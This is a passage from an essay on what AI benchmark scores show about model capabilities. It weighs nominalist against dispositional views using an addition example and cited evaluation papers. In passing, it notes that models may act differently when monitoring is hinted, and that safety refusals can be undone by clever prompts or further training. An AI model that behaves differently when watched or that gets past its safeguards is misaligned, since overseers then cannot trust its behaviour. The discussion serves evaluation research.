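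Something like this attitude is common among people who build products. In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) argue that a company building on a language model needs to know whether the system works on the company's own task, "regardless of abstract capabilities". Their example is an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a bereavement discount the airline didn't offer, for which a Canadian court held the airline liable. Depending on the chatbot's instructions, one could say that it failed to follow rules or that it lacked common sense. Saxon and colleagues doubt that any general benchmark would have predicted the failure. They suggest a test that doesn't require defining common sense, in which an expert writes down the airline's rules, a second language model plays difficult customers, and a program checks the answers against the rules.

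### Three definitions and three engineers

The fullest recent argument for a position near nominalism comes from Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*. Their target is "intelligence" rather than capabilities in general, and they allow that intelligence may exist, but they argue that evaluators gain nothing by invoking it. They start with a set of tasks, a probability distribution *Q* over those tasks, and a model's score on each task, from 0 to 1. They then define three things that an evaluator might measure:

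1. Generality is the model's expected score on a task drawn from *Q*.
2. Stability is its combined score on a fixed subset of the tasks.
3. Realism also uses the expected score over *Q*, but assumes that each score derives from a latent quantity, which is a list of numbers that belongs to the model and that a separate function for each task converts into a score.

For example, a model that scores 0.9 on addition and 0.5 on subtraction has a generality of 0.7 when *Q* makes the two tasks equally likely.

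Generality and realism give the same number whenever the latent quantity produces the scores. Without further restrictions, such a quantity is trivial to find. We could give every model a serial number and let each task's function look up the score of the model with that number. Realism is a substantial claim only if the latent quantity is simple, for instance if two or three numbers predict a model's scores on hundreds of tasks. The definition doesn't require this, so it doesn't really capture the view that Dhar and colleagues reject.

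To show that generality doesn't depend on the other two assumptions, they imagine three engineers who each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The generality engineer optimises average performance across all three sports and gets a robot that plays them all. The stability engineer optimises only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The realism engineer assumes there is an "athletic intelligence", but no finite list of numbers can reconcile the conflicting demands of the three sports.

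The generality engineer succeeds because *Q* includes polo. If the stability engineer's fixed list had included polo, that robot would have had the same training. If someone asked the generality engineer's robot to fence, it would be in the same position as the stability engineer's robot at polo. The realism engineer's failure is also puzzling, because if the demands of the three sports conflict, they should obstruct anyone who builds one robot for all three. Dhar and colleagues even describe the successful robot as having learned "a representation that transfers flexibly across all tasks", which sounds a lot like athletic intelligence.

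### Who supplies the tasks and their order?

The thought experiment leaves open where *Q* comes from. Dhar and colleagues say that evaluators need only a diverse and representative sample of tasks, not a canonical set of core challenges, but the sample still has to represent some particular population of tasks. Suppose one model gets 90% of short addition problems right and 20% of long ones, and another gets 70% of both. The first model wins by 83% to 70% if a tenth of the problems are long, but loses by 55% to 70% if half are. Which model is more general therefore depends on how much weight evaluators give to long problems.

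Researchers also disagree about which summary of the scores to use. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, contrasts defining generality by minimum performance across tasks with defining it by the number and diversity of tasks an agent has mastered. A model that scores 95% on nine tasks and 10% on a tenth has a higher average than one that scores 70% on all ten, but a much lower minimum.

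Dhar and colleagues themselves criticise averages when they argue that generality is the only thing an evaluation needs. Two models can have the same average even though one fails only trivial tasks and the other fails only the hardest, so they reject any measure that depends on the average alone. Their own definition of generality depends on the average alone, and at this point they switch to a different definition, adapted from *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021).

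Hernández-Orallo and colleagues plot an agent's success rate against task difficulty. They call an agent fully general if it succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and fails at every harder one. An agent that departs from this pattern has a larger "spread", and its generality is 1 divided by the spread. They measure capability separately, as the area under the curve. Both measures are necessary because equally general agents can differ in capability. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) gave an example using an earlier measure of generality, under which an agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 and one that is perfect only up to difficulty 2 are both infinitely general.

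The adapted formula doesn't work as intended, because it measures how tightly a model's successes cluster around their own average difficulty, whatever that average is. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 5 gets a generality of about 0.31, and one that solves everything up to difficulty 2 gets 1.22. A model that solves only tasks between difficulties 9 and 10 gets 3.46, even though it fails all easier ones. The original formula gives this last model about 0.24.

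The evaluator could easily go back to the original formula, but would still need to know which tasks are difficult. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that difficulty can be based on properties of the task, the resources needed to solve it, or how other agents did. When they compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species, which program was most general depended on how they measured difficulty. When they counted how many of a flower's ten most similar flowers belonged to another species, the most general program was a kind of decision tree. When they used the number of steps a decision tree needed to classify the flower, it was a support vector machine, a different kind of classifier.

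A good ordering of tasks by difficulty makes predictions possible, because a fully general agent that solves one task will also solve every easier one. But an ordering that suits one agent may not suit another. On puzzles that ask for the next letter in a series, two simple programs that looked for arithmetic progressions solved some hard series but failed easy ones that followed a different pattern. In an experiment that tested ten rats' memory for up to 72 odours, most rats did about as well with many odours as with few, so the number of odours did little to predict their mistakes.

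If length does predict which sums a model gets wrong, the model's performances follow a pattern that its average score doesn't show. A nominalist can accept this, treat the ordering of sums by length as one more way to group performances, and keep it for as long as it predicts well. The prediction then depends on how well the ordering has predicted so far.

### Does learning theory help?

Dhar and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of generality. An evaluator draws *n* tasks independently from *Q*, tests the model on *m* items from each, and uses the average to estimate performance over all of *Q*. According to the theorem, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(*nm*). But the derivation gives a sum of two terms, one shrinking as 1/√*m* and the other as 1/√*n*, and the theorem doesn't follow from that. Ignoring constants, with ten tasks and 1,000 items per task, the sum is about 0.35,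 while the theorem's formula gives 0.01. Thousands of items can't make up for having only ten tasks, just as Qiu found that 100 problems couldn't make up for having only ten templates.

The theorem extends a result from *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter 2011, first published in 2000). Baxter says that both the number of tasks and the number of examples per task must be large enough. His "central assumption" is that the tasks come from an environment of related tasks, and his guarantee covers only new tasks from the same environment. He mentions an experiment in which researchers trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others. The learner still received examples of each new character, whereas someone reading a benchmark score usually wants to know how the model will do on tasks without further training.

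Baxter also notes that good average performance limits how common very bad performance on individual tasks can be, but doesn't rule it out. If the average error over the environment is 10%, at most one task in five can have an error of 50% or more.

So the theorem assumes that future tasks will come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which is the main thing a sceptic would question. With the mistake corrected, the theorem becomes the sampling view applied to tasks instead of items. A realist could use it just as well as a nominalist, and it doesn't help anyone with tasks outside *Q*.

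### Predicting as if there were a success rate

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave nominalists a better resource. He thought of probabilities as a person's degrees of belief, so he didn't need "the model's true success rate" to refer to anything real. He started instead from exchangeability, his name for the judgement that the order of the cases makes no difference to their joint probability. An evaluator who judges ten addition problems exchangeable thinks that nine right answers followed by a wrong one are as probable as a wrong answer followed by nine right ones.

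De Finetti proved in the 1930s that anyone who makes this judgement about a series that could continue indefinitely must predict as if there were a fixed but unknown success rate *p*. Their probability for any particular sequence with *k* right answers out of *n* must equal the average of *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over the possible values of *p*, under some weighting of those values. This is approximately true for a stretch of a much longer finite series. The evaluator can therefore calculate with an unknown success rate, and revise their opinion of it as results come in, without believing that the model has one.

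If the evaluator gives equal weight to every *p* between 0 and 1, the result is a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace published in the eighteenth century. After *k* successes in *n* trials, the probability of success on the next trial is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For the addition model, this is 361/402, or about 90%, the same as when the weight was spread equally over the possible totals. Other starting weights usually give similar answers. An evaluator who began as if they had already seen ten right answers and ten wrong ones would arrive at about 88%.

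Exchangeability doesn't guarantee that anyone learns from the results, though. The equal weights in the no-free-lunch argument are also exchangeable, and they correspond to certainty that *p* is one half, which no number of results can change.

The theorem also leaves open how the evaluator should describe the results. The invented verb "sadds" applies to a model that gets problems of up to five digits right and longer ones wrong. We can mark each answer by whether it fits "sadds" instead of by whether it is right. All 400 problems were short, so the 360 right answers are the ones that fit. If the evaluator judges the problems exchangeable with respect to fitting "sadds", Laplace's rule gives a 90% probability that the next answer will fit too, which for a six-digit problem means it will be wrong. If the evaluator instead judges them exchangeable with respect to being right, the same rule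 and data give a 90% probability that the answer will be right.

A careful evaluator might make neither judgement and treat the problems of each length as a separate series. De Finetti called this partial exchangeability. Results on one length can still affect the evaluator's expectations about another, and the evaluator again decides by how much.

### What record does "reasoning" have?

Goodman's theory of entrenchment is meant to settle which description to use by favouring the predicates that people have often projected successfully, such as "adds" rather than "sadds" and "green" rather than "grue". Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, calls this conclusion somewhat pessimistic, because for all we know our vocabulary is a historical accident. The philosopher W. V. Quine, however, thought that certain properties strike us as natural because noticing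 them helped our ancestors survive, so their success is probably not an accident.

That reassurance is weaker when the subject is AI. Our words for mental abilities have a long record, but nearly all of it concerns people. Someone who can follow a legal argument can usually also work out a seating plan in which two guests refuse to sit together, so judging from one task that a person "reasons well" helps predict how they will do on others. We can't assume the same of a language model. Saxon and colleagues point out that a scholar and an answer key can both score 100% on an exam. Saying that the scholar "knows the subject" helps predict their answers to new questions, but saying it of the answer key doesn't.

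Narrow descriptions of AI models have predicted performance fairly well. According to Saxon and colleagues, scores on a benchmark predict scores on similar test sets so often that researchers can take a mismatch as evidence that the test items leaked into the training data. The record for "reasoning" is less clear. Some researchers cite benchmark scores as evidence of reasoning, while others cite failures to generalise across tasks or over time as evidence against it, and Saxon and colleagues remark that claims of general ability are hard to disprove conclusively. A prediction that nobody can show to be wrong doesn't add much to a track record, so it is a poor basis for entrenching a word. Developers could build a better record by announcing which new tasks a model with a high "reasoning" score should do well on, and then checking. Until they do, a nominalist has good reason to prefer narrower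 terms.

### Features that match no human category

The most useful terms for predicting a neural network's behaviour may not exist in any human language. Buckner bases this suggestion on adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a network. In a well-known case, a change too small for people to see made an image classifier label a panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers at first assumed that such networks had learned random noise in their training images.

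But Buckner describes a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues in which networks trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary new photographs well. When the researchers stripped the training images of features that people can't recognise, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. These features must therefore contain real information about what is in a picture. Quine's story may explain why people notice greenness, but it doesn't show that predicates people can't perceive are worse for prediction.

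This partly suits nominalists, who don't need a useful grouping to match a human concept. But it is awkward for anyone who relies on entrenchment, because "recognises pandas" is our label for a set of performances that may depend on features we can't see. Once someone alters those features, we can no longer use the label to predict the network's answers.

Buckner adds that a useful feature could also be an artefact of the processing method. Lens flare in a photograph reliably indicates where the lights were, but the lens produces it as much as the scene does. He suggests checking whether different kinds of network find the same feature, and whether intervening on the feature changes anything else. These checks investigate where a pattern comes from, which goes beyond recording that it has held so far.

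### Pluralism about intelligence

Human categories may be the wrong ones for AI models. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum of opinion from intelligence realism to pluralism. Realists believe in a single universal capacity that scientists can discover and use to rank systems. Pluralists believe in many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of agent and environment, with no common scale.

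Desert ants, one example for the pluralist side, find their way home by keeping track of how far and in which directions they have walked. This works well on featureless ground but would be disastrous in a forest, where an animal does better with landmarks. A realist can reply that both strategies solve the same problem of planning a path. The pluralist answers that "path planning" is a description that an observer imposes, and that animals with different bodies and surroundings have different problems.

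Pluralists make the same point about arithmetic. When a language model produces correct sums, realists assume that it is doing the same kind of thing as a person adding. Pluralists suspect that it is matching statistical patterns, and that people call this "arithmetic" afterwards because the outputs match a person's. If they are right, knowing how human addition generalises does little to help us predict how the model's will. Pluralists therefore want separate evaluations for separate domains. They may also see steadily improving scores as progress on particular benchmarks, rather than as the progress towards general intelligence that realists see. Oldenburg and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute.

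Pluralism supports the nominalist's distrust of broad terms, but it is a different view. A pluralist can believe that an ant has a real navigation system that gets it home. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that believing intelligence is real and believing it is a single thing are separable commitments, although they use "realism" for the combination. Someone could reject general intelligence and still think that a model has hundreds of narrow, real capabilities. Pluralism taken to its limit also causes trouble for prediction, because if every performance belonged entirely to its own context, we would have no basis for expecting anything in a new one.

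### Using a regularity that nobody has explained

The main objection to nominalism is that it doesn't explain why successes cluster. A model that gets one five-digit sum right tends to get others right too, and a random guess would almost never produce even one correct answer. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if 360 correct answers had nothing in common besides the word we use to group them. But on the nominalist view, "it can add" only restates that the model got those answers right, so it can't explain why.

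Dhar and colleagues reply to a version of this objection about intelligence. They argue that scores on different tasks could be correlated because the tasks make overlapping demands and share inductive biases, meaning assumptions that favour some solutions over others. Addition and subtraction problems both involve reading numbers, so a model that misreads numbers will do badly on both. By Occam's razor, we then don't need a general intelligence to explain the correlation. This is a reasonable case against a single general capacity, but it replaces that capacity with several smaller properties of the model, and one of these, being able to read numbers, looks like a capability in its own right.

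A stricter nominalist can decline to explain the clustering, on the grounds that people can use a regularity without understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. They were right to, because they had a long record of patients who felt better, and waiting for a mechanism would have denied many people relief. An evaluator with thousands of results on short sums is similarly entitled to expect success on more short sums.

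It is hard to know how far the regularity extends. Suppose someone tests a calculator with an eight-digit display on 1,000 sums with totals of eight digits or fewer, and it gets them all right. If they judge a sum with a nine-digit total exchangeable with these, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1,001/1,002 that the calculator will get it right, but it will get it wrong. A nominalist who had seen other calculators fail in this way would not judge the sums exchangeable, but for a new kind of AI model, there may be few earlier models to learn from.

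## The essentialist view: a capability is a stable property of the model

A simple calculator has an adding circuit that adds digits in pairs from the right and carries a one whenever a pair comes to ten or more. It uses the same procedure for 12 + 7 and 41,203,877 + 12,514,102, so anyone who knows how the circuit works can expect right answers to sums that nobody has typed in. The circuit has only eight places, so they can also expect it to fail when a total needs nine.

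Essentialists think a capability is a stable property of an AI model. On their view, benchmark scores generalise to untested inputs when the same property causes the model's performance on both the tested and the untested inputs.

A nominalist can prefer "adds" to "sadds" only because of their track records, but an essentialist can say that "adds" is the better description if the same thing in the model produces the answers to both short and long sums, and that "sadds" is better if whatever produces the short answers stops working at five digits. Goodman's riddle then becomes a question of fact about the model, which is attractive provided that such a fact exists and a test can find it.

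### Gold and things that look like gold

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), John Locke distinguished between nominal and real essence. The nominal essence of gold is the idea people attach to the word "gold". In a passage quoted in the Bodleian Libraries' *Substance and Substratum*, this is the idea of a yellow, malleable, fusible body of a certain weight. The real essence is the arrangement of tiny parts on which those qualities depend. Locke didn't know what that arrangement was, but we now know that every atom of gold has 79 protons.

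The real essence explains why the qualities occur together. Someone with only a list of the qualities has seen yellow, heavy and malleable go together many times, but can't say whether the next yellow lump will also resist acid. If two lumps have the same inner constitution, they should also share the qualities nobody has checked. An essentialist wants "can add" to work the same way, with something in the model that explains the observed right answers.

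Locke's account of essence gives the essentialist view doubtful support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Real Essence*, the Scholastic philosophers before him believed that a single "substantial form" both caused a thing's qualities and made it a member of its species. For Locke, the real essence causes the qualities, but people sort things into species by the nominal essence, which they put together from similarities they notice. He made an exception for mathematics, where the definition of a triangle is all there is to being a triangle. The exception covers addition, but not a model's ability to add, which depends on the model's inner workings as gold's colour depends on its atoms.

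A common name therefore doesn't guarantee a common cause. *The Univocity of Real Essence in Locke* takes Locke's main lesson to be that our words for species often group things we would separate if we knew their real essences. "Can add" may well be such a phrase. It applies to a calculator, to a ten-year-old, and to a program that looks up answers in a table of every sum of two numbers up to 99,999, but only the program is certain to fail on six-digit numbers.

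Forrai's *Locke on Substance in General* discusses an interpretation on which Locke's "substance" is an underlying structure that explains why certain observable properties regularly occur together. Twentieth-century work on natural kinds, which are groupings that exist whether or not anyone has named them, contains a similar idea. In his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds", Quine answered Goodman by proposing that a projectible predicate is one that is true of all and only the things of a kind. On this view, "green" is projectible and "grue" is not because only green things form a kind. He thought that science gradually replaces the sense of similarity we inherited from our ancestors, as when chemists sort substances by their molecules instead of by their look and taste. We may also need to replace our sense of which problems are "the same task" for a language model.

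Starting in the 1980s, the philosopher Richard Boyd developed a looser account, which suits biology better. On this account, a kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism holds together, and no single property is essential. Tigers, for example, seem to have no inner property that all of them share and nothing else has, and one born without stripes is still a tiger. But tigers tend to share stripes, a body plan and a way of hunting, because common descent and interbreeding keep these traits together.

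AI capabilities are more plausibly clusters than essences, since nobody expects to find the equivalent of 79 protons in a language model that reasons well. But clusters give weaker grounds for generalising. Whatever follows from having 79 protons is true of every piece of gold, while a generalisation about tigers has exceptions and holds only as long as the underlying mechanism keeps operating. If skill at short sums and skill at long sums belong to one cluster, an evaluator should expect to find them together most of the time, but would want to know what keeps them together before relying on that for an unusual model.

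### Two conditions for a valid test

Psychologists have long argued about whether their tests measure anything real. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, describes several positions, including realism and operationalism. For a realist, "intelligence" refers to something that exists independently of the tests and affects people's scores. For an operationalist, the word means only the procedure for measuring it, such as a particular IQ test. An operationalist about addition would say that "can add" just means doing well on the 400 problems. The claim about longer numbers would then concern a different attribute, and the score would not license it.

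Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, take the realist side. They call a test valid for measuring an attribute if two conditions hold:

1. The attribute exists.
2. Differences in the attribute cause differences in the outcomes of the test.

A bathroom scale meets both conditions because people have weights and a greater weight causes a higher reading. Correlation is not enough for validity. Larger language models tend to have larger vocabularies and to be better at sums, so a vocabulary test might predict addition scores fairly well without being a valid test of addition. Hood (2009) points out in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* that this definition is demanding, since no psychological test can be valid in this sense unless some version of scientific realism is true.

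The second condition concerns differences, which in practice are usually between test-takers. This leaves a gap in the essentialist's argument. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by the same three authors, helps explain the gap by arguing that a cause of differences between people need not operate within any individual.

Suppose developers train ten models on different amounts of arithmetic. The amount of practice explains why some models score higher than others on both short and long sums. Yet each model might recall the answers to short sums and work out long ones by a separate procedure. The test could still satisfy both conditions, because an attribute that differs between the models causes the differences in their scores. But the evaluator wouldn't have found one property that links a particular model's answers on tested problems to its answers on untested ones. To find that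 property, researchers have to represent the processes within the individual model, as Borsboom and colleagues say of people.

### Capabilities as dispositions

A wine glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would probably break if something struck it hard enough. Philosophers call such a property a disposition, meaning one defined by what a thing would do under given conditions. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, argue that capabilities are dispositions, and they write what an evaluator needs to know as

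p(*v* | π, θ).

This is the probability of a behaviour *v*, given the relevant features π of the context and the relevant properties θ of the system. For the glass, *v* is breaking, π includes the force of the blow, and θ includes what the glass is made of. For addition, *v* is a correct answer, π might include the number of digits, and θ is whatever in the model affects its success.

On this view, a capability is a relationship between context and behaviour, which a single percentage can't express. Voudouris and colleagues imagine measuring the temperature of a cup of tea with eight makeshift indicators, including marked tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and people's hands. Five of the eight react, so the tea has a temperature of "62.5%". This number tends to rise with the heat of the tea, but it depends on which indicators happened to be available, and nobody could use it to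 predict whether the tea would melt wax. They think an average score on a mathematics benchmark has the same defects.

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, uses mazes to make a similar contrast. One evaluator reports the share of test mazes a system solved, and another reports the largest maze size it solves reliably. Adding a hundred tiny mazes to the test would raise the first figure but should not change the second, because the second describes the system.

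Voudouris and colleagues take three commitments from the philosophical literature on dispositions:

1. A disposition has a causal basis: properties of the system and of the context together cause the behaviour.
2. It comes in degrees, so one material can be more fragile than another.
3. It allows comparisons, even between systems that nobody has tested in identical conditions.

The first commitment doesn't require anyone to know the mechanism. One can find out how hard a blow a glass withstands without knowing any chemistry, by hitting identical glasses with different amounts of force. On the second, Voudouris and colleagues say that the probability of the behaviour varies continuously, but elsewhere they allow for sharp thresholds. A calculator that always succeeds up to eight digits and always fails at nine has such a threshold, but its ability can still be a matter of degree, in the sense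 that a calculator with ten places can do more than one with eight.

They also separate capabilities from propensities by which features of the context matter. A capability varies with the demands of a task, such as the length of the numbers, while a propensity varies with incentives, such as whether a user gives a moral justification for a forbidden request, seems to be in urgent need, or hints that someone is monitoring the conversation. These incentives change how inclined the model is to carry out the request, but not how hard the request is. A model that refuses to explain how to pick a lock may still be able to do so, so its refusals are evidence about its propensity and perhaps not about its capability.

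### Measuring the ability to add

Voudouris and colleagues illustrate their four-step method with arithmetic, so readers can see what each step contributes to a claim about longer numbers.

The evaluator first decides which system the claim is about. A language model alone and the same model with a calculator attached are different systems, and may perform very differently on eight-digit sums. Identifying the system doesn't yet justify any conclusion about long numbers, but an evaluator who skips this step can easily attribute one system's result to another.

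The evaluator next hypothesises which features of a problem cause the model to succeed or fail. Voudouris and colleagues suggest the number of steps, the number of digits and the complexity of the carrying. The choice matters because these features don't always occur together. The sum 41,203,877 + 12,514,102 is long but involves no carrying, while 999 + 1 is short and involves a carry at every place. The first sum should be harder for the model if length causes its mistakes, and the second should be harder if carrying does. At this stage the evaluator has only conditional predictions, but they are precise enough to test.

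The third step is to measure those features before testing the model. An evaluator who calls a problem "hard" because the model got it wrong can't say in advance how hard an untested problem will be. But anyone can count the digits and carries in a problem that no model has seen, so an evaluator can place tested and untested problems on the same scale.

Finally, the evaluator varies the features systematically and maps how the probability of success changes. Suppose the 400 addition problems include 100 each in which the longer number has two, three, four and five digits, and the model gets 97, 94, 89 and 80 of them right. The overall score is still 90%, but the breakdown shows that the odds of success (right answers divided by wrong ones) roughly halve with each extra digit, from about 32 to 16, 8 and 4.

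If that pattern continues, the odds at six digits will be 2 to 1, which is a success rate of 67%. The model will be right a third of the time at eight digits and only about 11% of the time at ten. So an evaluator who takes this approach will predict a specific success rate for each length rather than extend the 90% to longer numbers. These predictions also don't depend on the mix of problems in the benchmark. A test with only five-digit problems would have given a score of 80%, but that score lies on the same curve.

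Voudouris and colleagues claim that measurements of this kind "can be extrapolated beyond the tested range". They consider this essential for safety, because nobody can ethically ask a model to design a working virus to see whether it succeeds. They propose testing harmless tasks that make the same demands, and compare this to how engineers estimate the strength of a material from its behaviour under safe loads.

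The comparison makes the method look somewhat stronger than it is. Engineers have broken many samples of steel and have a theory of why it breaks, but Voudouris and colleagues themselves say that there is no mature theory yet of which features of a problem affect a language model's performance. Goodman's riddle also applies, because the four points on the addition curve fit equally well with a model whose odds halve up to five digits and then drop to zero. Within the tested range, the map is a good guide to combinations that nobody has tried, such as four-digit sums with an unusual pattern of carries. Beyond five digits, it licenses a prediction only if the evaluator has some further reason to think that whatever produced the curve still works in the same way.

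### What it means for a model to try

People often fail at things they can do. A good cook may burn dinner when the phone rings. Burden gives the example of a dog, which has some intelligence but fails a written intelligence test because it can't read. Philosophers have long tried to capture this with a conditional: a person has an ability if they would succeed if they tried. Burden says his view of capabilities broadly corresponds to the conditional analysis of model capabilities, a recent version of this idea for AI.

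On this analysis, a model can add if, under some set of background conditions, such as a suitable prompt, it reliably gets sums right whenever it "tries" to. "Tries" is in quotation marks because the analysis doesn't assume that a model has intentions or makes an effort. A model counts as trying to add when adding explains its output better than any alternative, such as repeating a stored answer or producing a random number.

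Evaluators can check whether a model is attempting a sum by changing the input. If it is, changes that affect the sum should change its answer, and other changes shouldn't. Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer 4,505 whatever the question, then asks how many crates a warehouse has if it holds 4,120 and receives 385 more. The model correctly answers 4,505. But it still answers 4,505 if the delivery grows to 386 crates, so it was never attempting the sum. In ordinary conditions, a model that is trying will answer 4,506 to the new problem, and won't change its answer if the crates become barrels.

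An evaluator who follows this analysis discards the outputs that weren't attempts and counts successes among the rest. Suppose that 25 of the addition model's 40 failures were requests for more details about the warehouse instead of answers. The other 375 outputs were attempts, and 360 of them were right, so the model succeeds in 96% of its attempts. Another prompt might eliminate the 25 requests, which would change how often the model attempts the problem without necessarily changing how well it adds.

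This is why a failed test may not show that a model lacks a capability. The most important examples come from safety training. After developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, it produces far less hate speech, but a clever prompt or a little further training can often bring the behaviour back. The conditional analysis explains this as the model trying less often, though it would still succeed if it tried. Voudouris and colleagues would call this a change in the model's propensity rather than its capability.

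The same feature is a drawback for someone who wants predictions. A customer with a warehouse needs a right answer every time, but gets one 90% of the time, however often the model was "trying". The analysis can also hide the kind of boundary that Goodman's riddle is about. If the addition model answered every problem with more than five digits by saying that the warehouse has a great many crates, its output wouldn't change with the numbers. It therefore wouldn't be trying to add, and the evaluator would discard all these failures. The model would still count as able to add, although it never adds a long number. Defenders of the analysis advise caution when a model tries only on a narrow range of inputs. An evaluator should therefore report the success rate along with the number and kind of outputs discarded.

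### Abstractions and sleeping powders

Critics often accuse essentialism of reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as if it were a concrete thing. For example, someone notices that a model gets many sums right, calls the pattern "mathematical ability", and then says that this ability caused the right answers.

Burden, who wants evaluators to measure capabilities, takes this charge seriously but doesn't think it defeats his approach. Scientists constantly use hypothetical constructs, explanatory factors that nobody observes directly, such as gravity and centre of mass. To judge which constructs are justified, he proposes checking whether researchers share an understanding of what the construct means and whether they have evidence that their tests measure it. He gives special weight to whether the construct predicts results on future tests.

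This is sensible advice, but it doesn't quite justify essentialism. Predictive success shows that a construct is useful, which a nominalist would accept, but it takes more to show that the construct names a cause. For example, a ring's centre of mass lies in the hole. Engineers predict the ring's motion well by treating all its mass as if it were at that point, but nobody concludes that something in the hole is causing the motion.

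A related complaint is that citing a disposition only renames the regularity. In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, a would-be doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to make people sleep. Saying that a model gets sums right because it has a disposition to get sums right seems just as uninformative.

The doctor's answer still has some content, though. It implies that something about the opium caused the sleep, rather than the warm room or the late hour, and this could have been false. Similarly, if we say that a model has a disposition to add, we deny that its right answers came from the wording of the prompt or from the person who marked them. Voudouris and colleagues can add that their curve describes how success changes with length and carrying, which a bare record of successes does not. And because the evaluator chooses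 the length of the numbers, the results are evidence that length itself affects success, rather than just being correlated with something that does.

But this evidence shows only that longer numbers cause more mistakes. It doesn't show what in the model causes them, or whether the cause is the same at every length. Quine regarded a disposition term as a kind of promissory note, to be redeemed when someone describes the mechanism. Until then, a nominalist can make the same predictions as an essentialist from the curve of errors against length.

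### Do language models have capabilities at all?

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) doubts the first of Borsboom's two conditions. In people, reasoning is plausibly connected to mechanisms in the brain, but he argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than merely behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. Inferring the attribute from the behaviour requires especially strong evidence, which he thinks the realist must provide.

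Freiesleben considers three replies a realist could make. The first points to research on the internal components of models, but Freiesleben finds those results fragmentary and mostly limited to narrow behaviours. The second accepts that benchmarks measure no capabilities and reserves the word for humans. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what models do, whatever the metaphysical status of capabilities. The third says that a capability is the corresponding behaviour. Then it can't be a cause in the way Borsboom requires, since a model's behaviour on one set of tasks doesn't cause its behaviour on another.

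The last point seems right, and it rules out an easy compromise. The first point is weaker against modest claims than against ambitious ones. Freiesleben names addition among the narrow behaviours for which researchers have found mechanisms, so his argument allows someone to be a realist about addition and agnostic about reasoning. That broadly fits Boyd's view that only some of our words pick out real clusters.

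Behaviour is still some evidence for a capability. According to Rushing (2024), several critics of language models worry that people see minds everywhere, and advise giving behavioural tests no weight unless there is a theoretical reason to think the ability is present, such as a connection between the model's words and things in the world. In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing shows that this rule has an absurd consequence.

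A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that 10% of models have the special feature, that only these models can have the ability, and that half of them do. A randomly chosen model then has a 5% chance of having the ability. Under the rule, passing a test should leave this chance at 5%, but a pass does count once we know the feature is present. Suppose a pass raises the chance for models with the feature from 50% to 80%. The overall chance can then stay at 5% only if a model that passes has a 6.25% chance of having the feature, because 80% of 6.25% is 5%. That is below the 10% chance before the test, so passing makes the feature less likely and failing makes it more likely, which is the wrong way round.

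This argument doesn't refute Freiesleben, because he asks for strong evidence and doesn't deny that behaviour is evidence. The argument does mean that 360 right answers should raise an evaluator's confidence that the model has some property that produces them, but it doesn't settle how far that property extends.

### Capabilities that something hides

A fragile glass packed in a padded box would not break if someone dropped it. Philosophers say that the box masks the glass's fragility. The glass is still fragile, so the simple conditional "it would break if dropped" is not an adequate definition of fragility. A content filter similarly masks a model's ability to write instructions for a weapon by blocking every such answer before the user sees it.

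Voudouris and colleagues reply that the evaluator has to say what they are measuring. A glass is fragile, but much less so in its box. Likewise, the model has the capability, but the model with the filter may lack it. Both facts matter because users will only meet the filtered system, but someone may steal the model or find a way around the filter, just as a hard enough shake can break a glass in its box.

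People can protect any claim about capability from refutation by appealing to masks. If a model fails to add eight-digit numbers, they can say that it has the ability but something about the test masked it. They are sometimes right, as when a better prompt produces the missing answers. A reasonable rule would be to accept this explanation only from someone who can identify the mask and show what happens without it. If the mask is a content filter, the developer can switch it off and repeat the test.

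Safety training is a harder case for the conditional analysis because it changes the model's weights (the numerical settings that determine its outputs) rather than adding a separate barrier that could be removed. If it worked so well that no prompt could make the model try to produce hate speech, most people would say that the model had lost the ability. The conditional analysis might still imply that the model has it, because the model would succeed if it tried. Defenders of the analysis acknowledge this problem, and one amendment requires that the model have some action available in practice that would lead to success, which a perfectly trained model would lack.

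### Thin and thick stability

The claim that a capability is a stable property of a model can mean either of two things. The first, which we can call thin stability, is that a model's weights stay fixed once training stops, so the same input with the same settings always gives the same output probabilities. This is useful because an evaluator who repeats the 400 problems next month will get about the same score. But every frozen model has thin stability, including one that answers every question with a random word.

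The essentialist needs thick stability, which a model has when one cause produces its performances across many different inputs, as the adding circuit does in the calculator. Fixed weights don't guarantee this. A model could get one sum right by recalling it from a textbook, another by rounding and guessing, and a third by carrying digits, and still handle each sum the same way every time.

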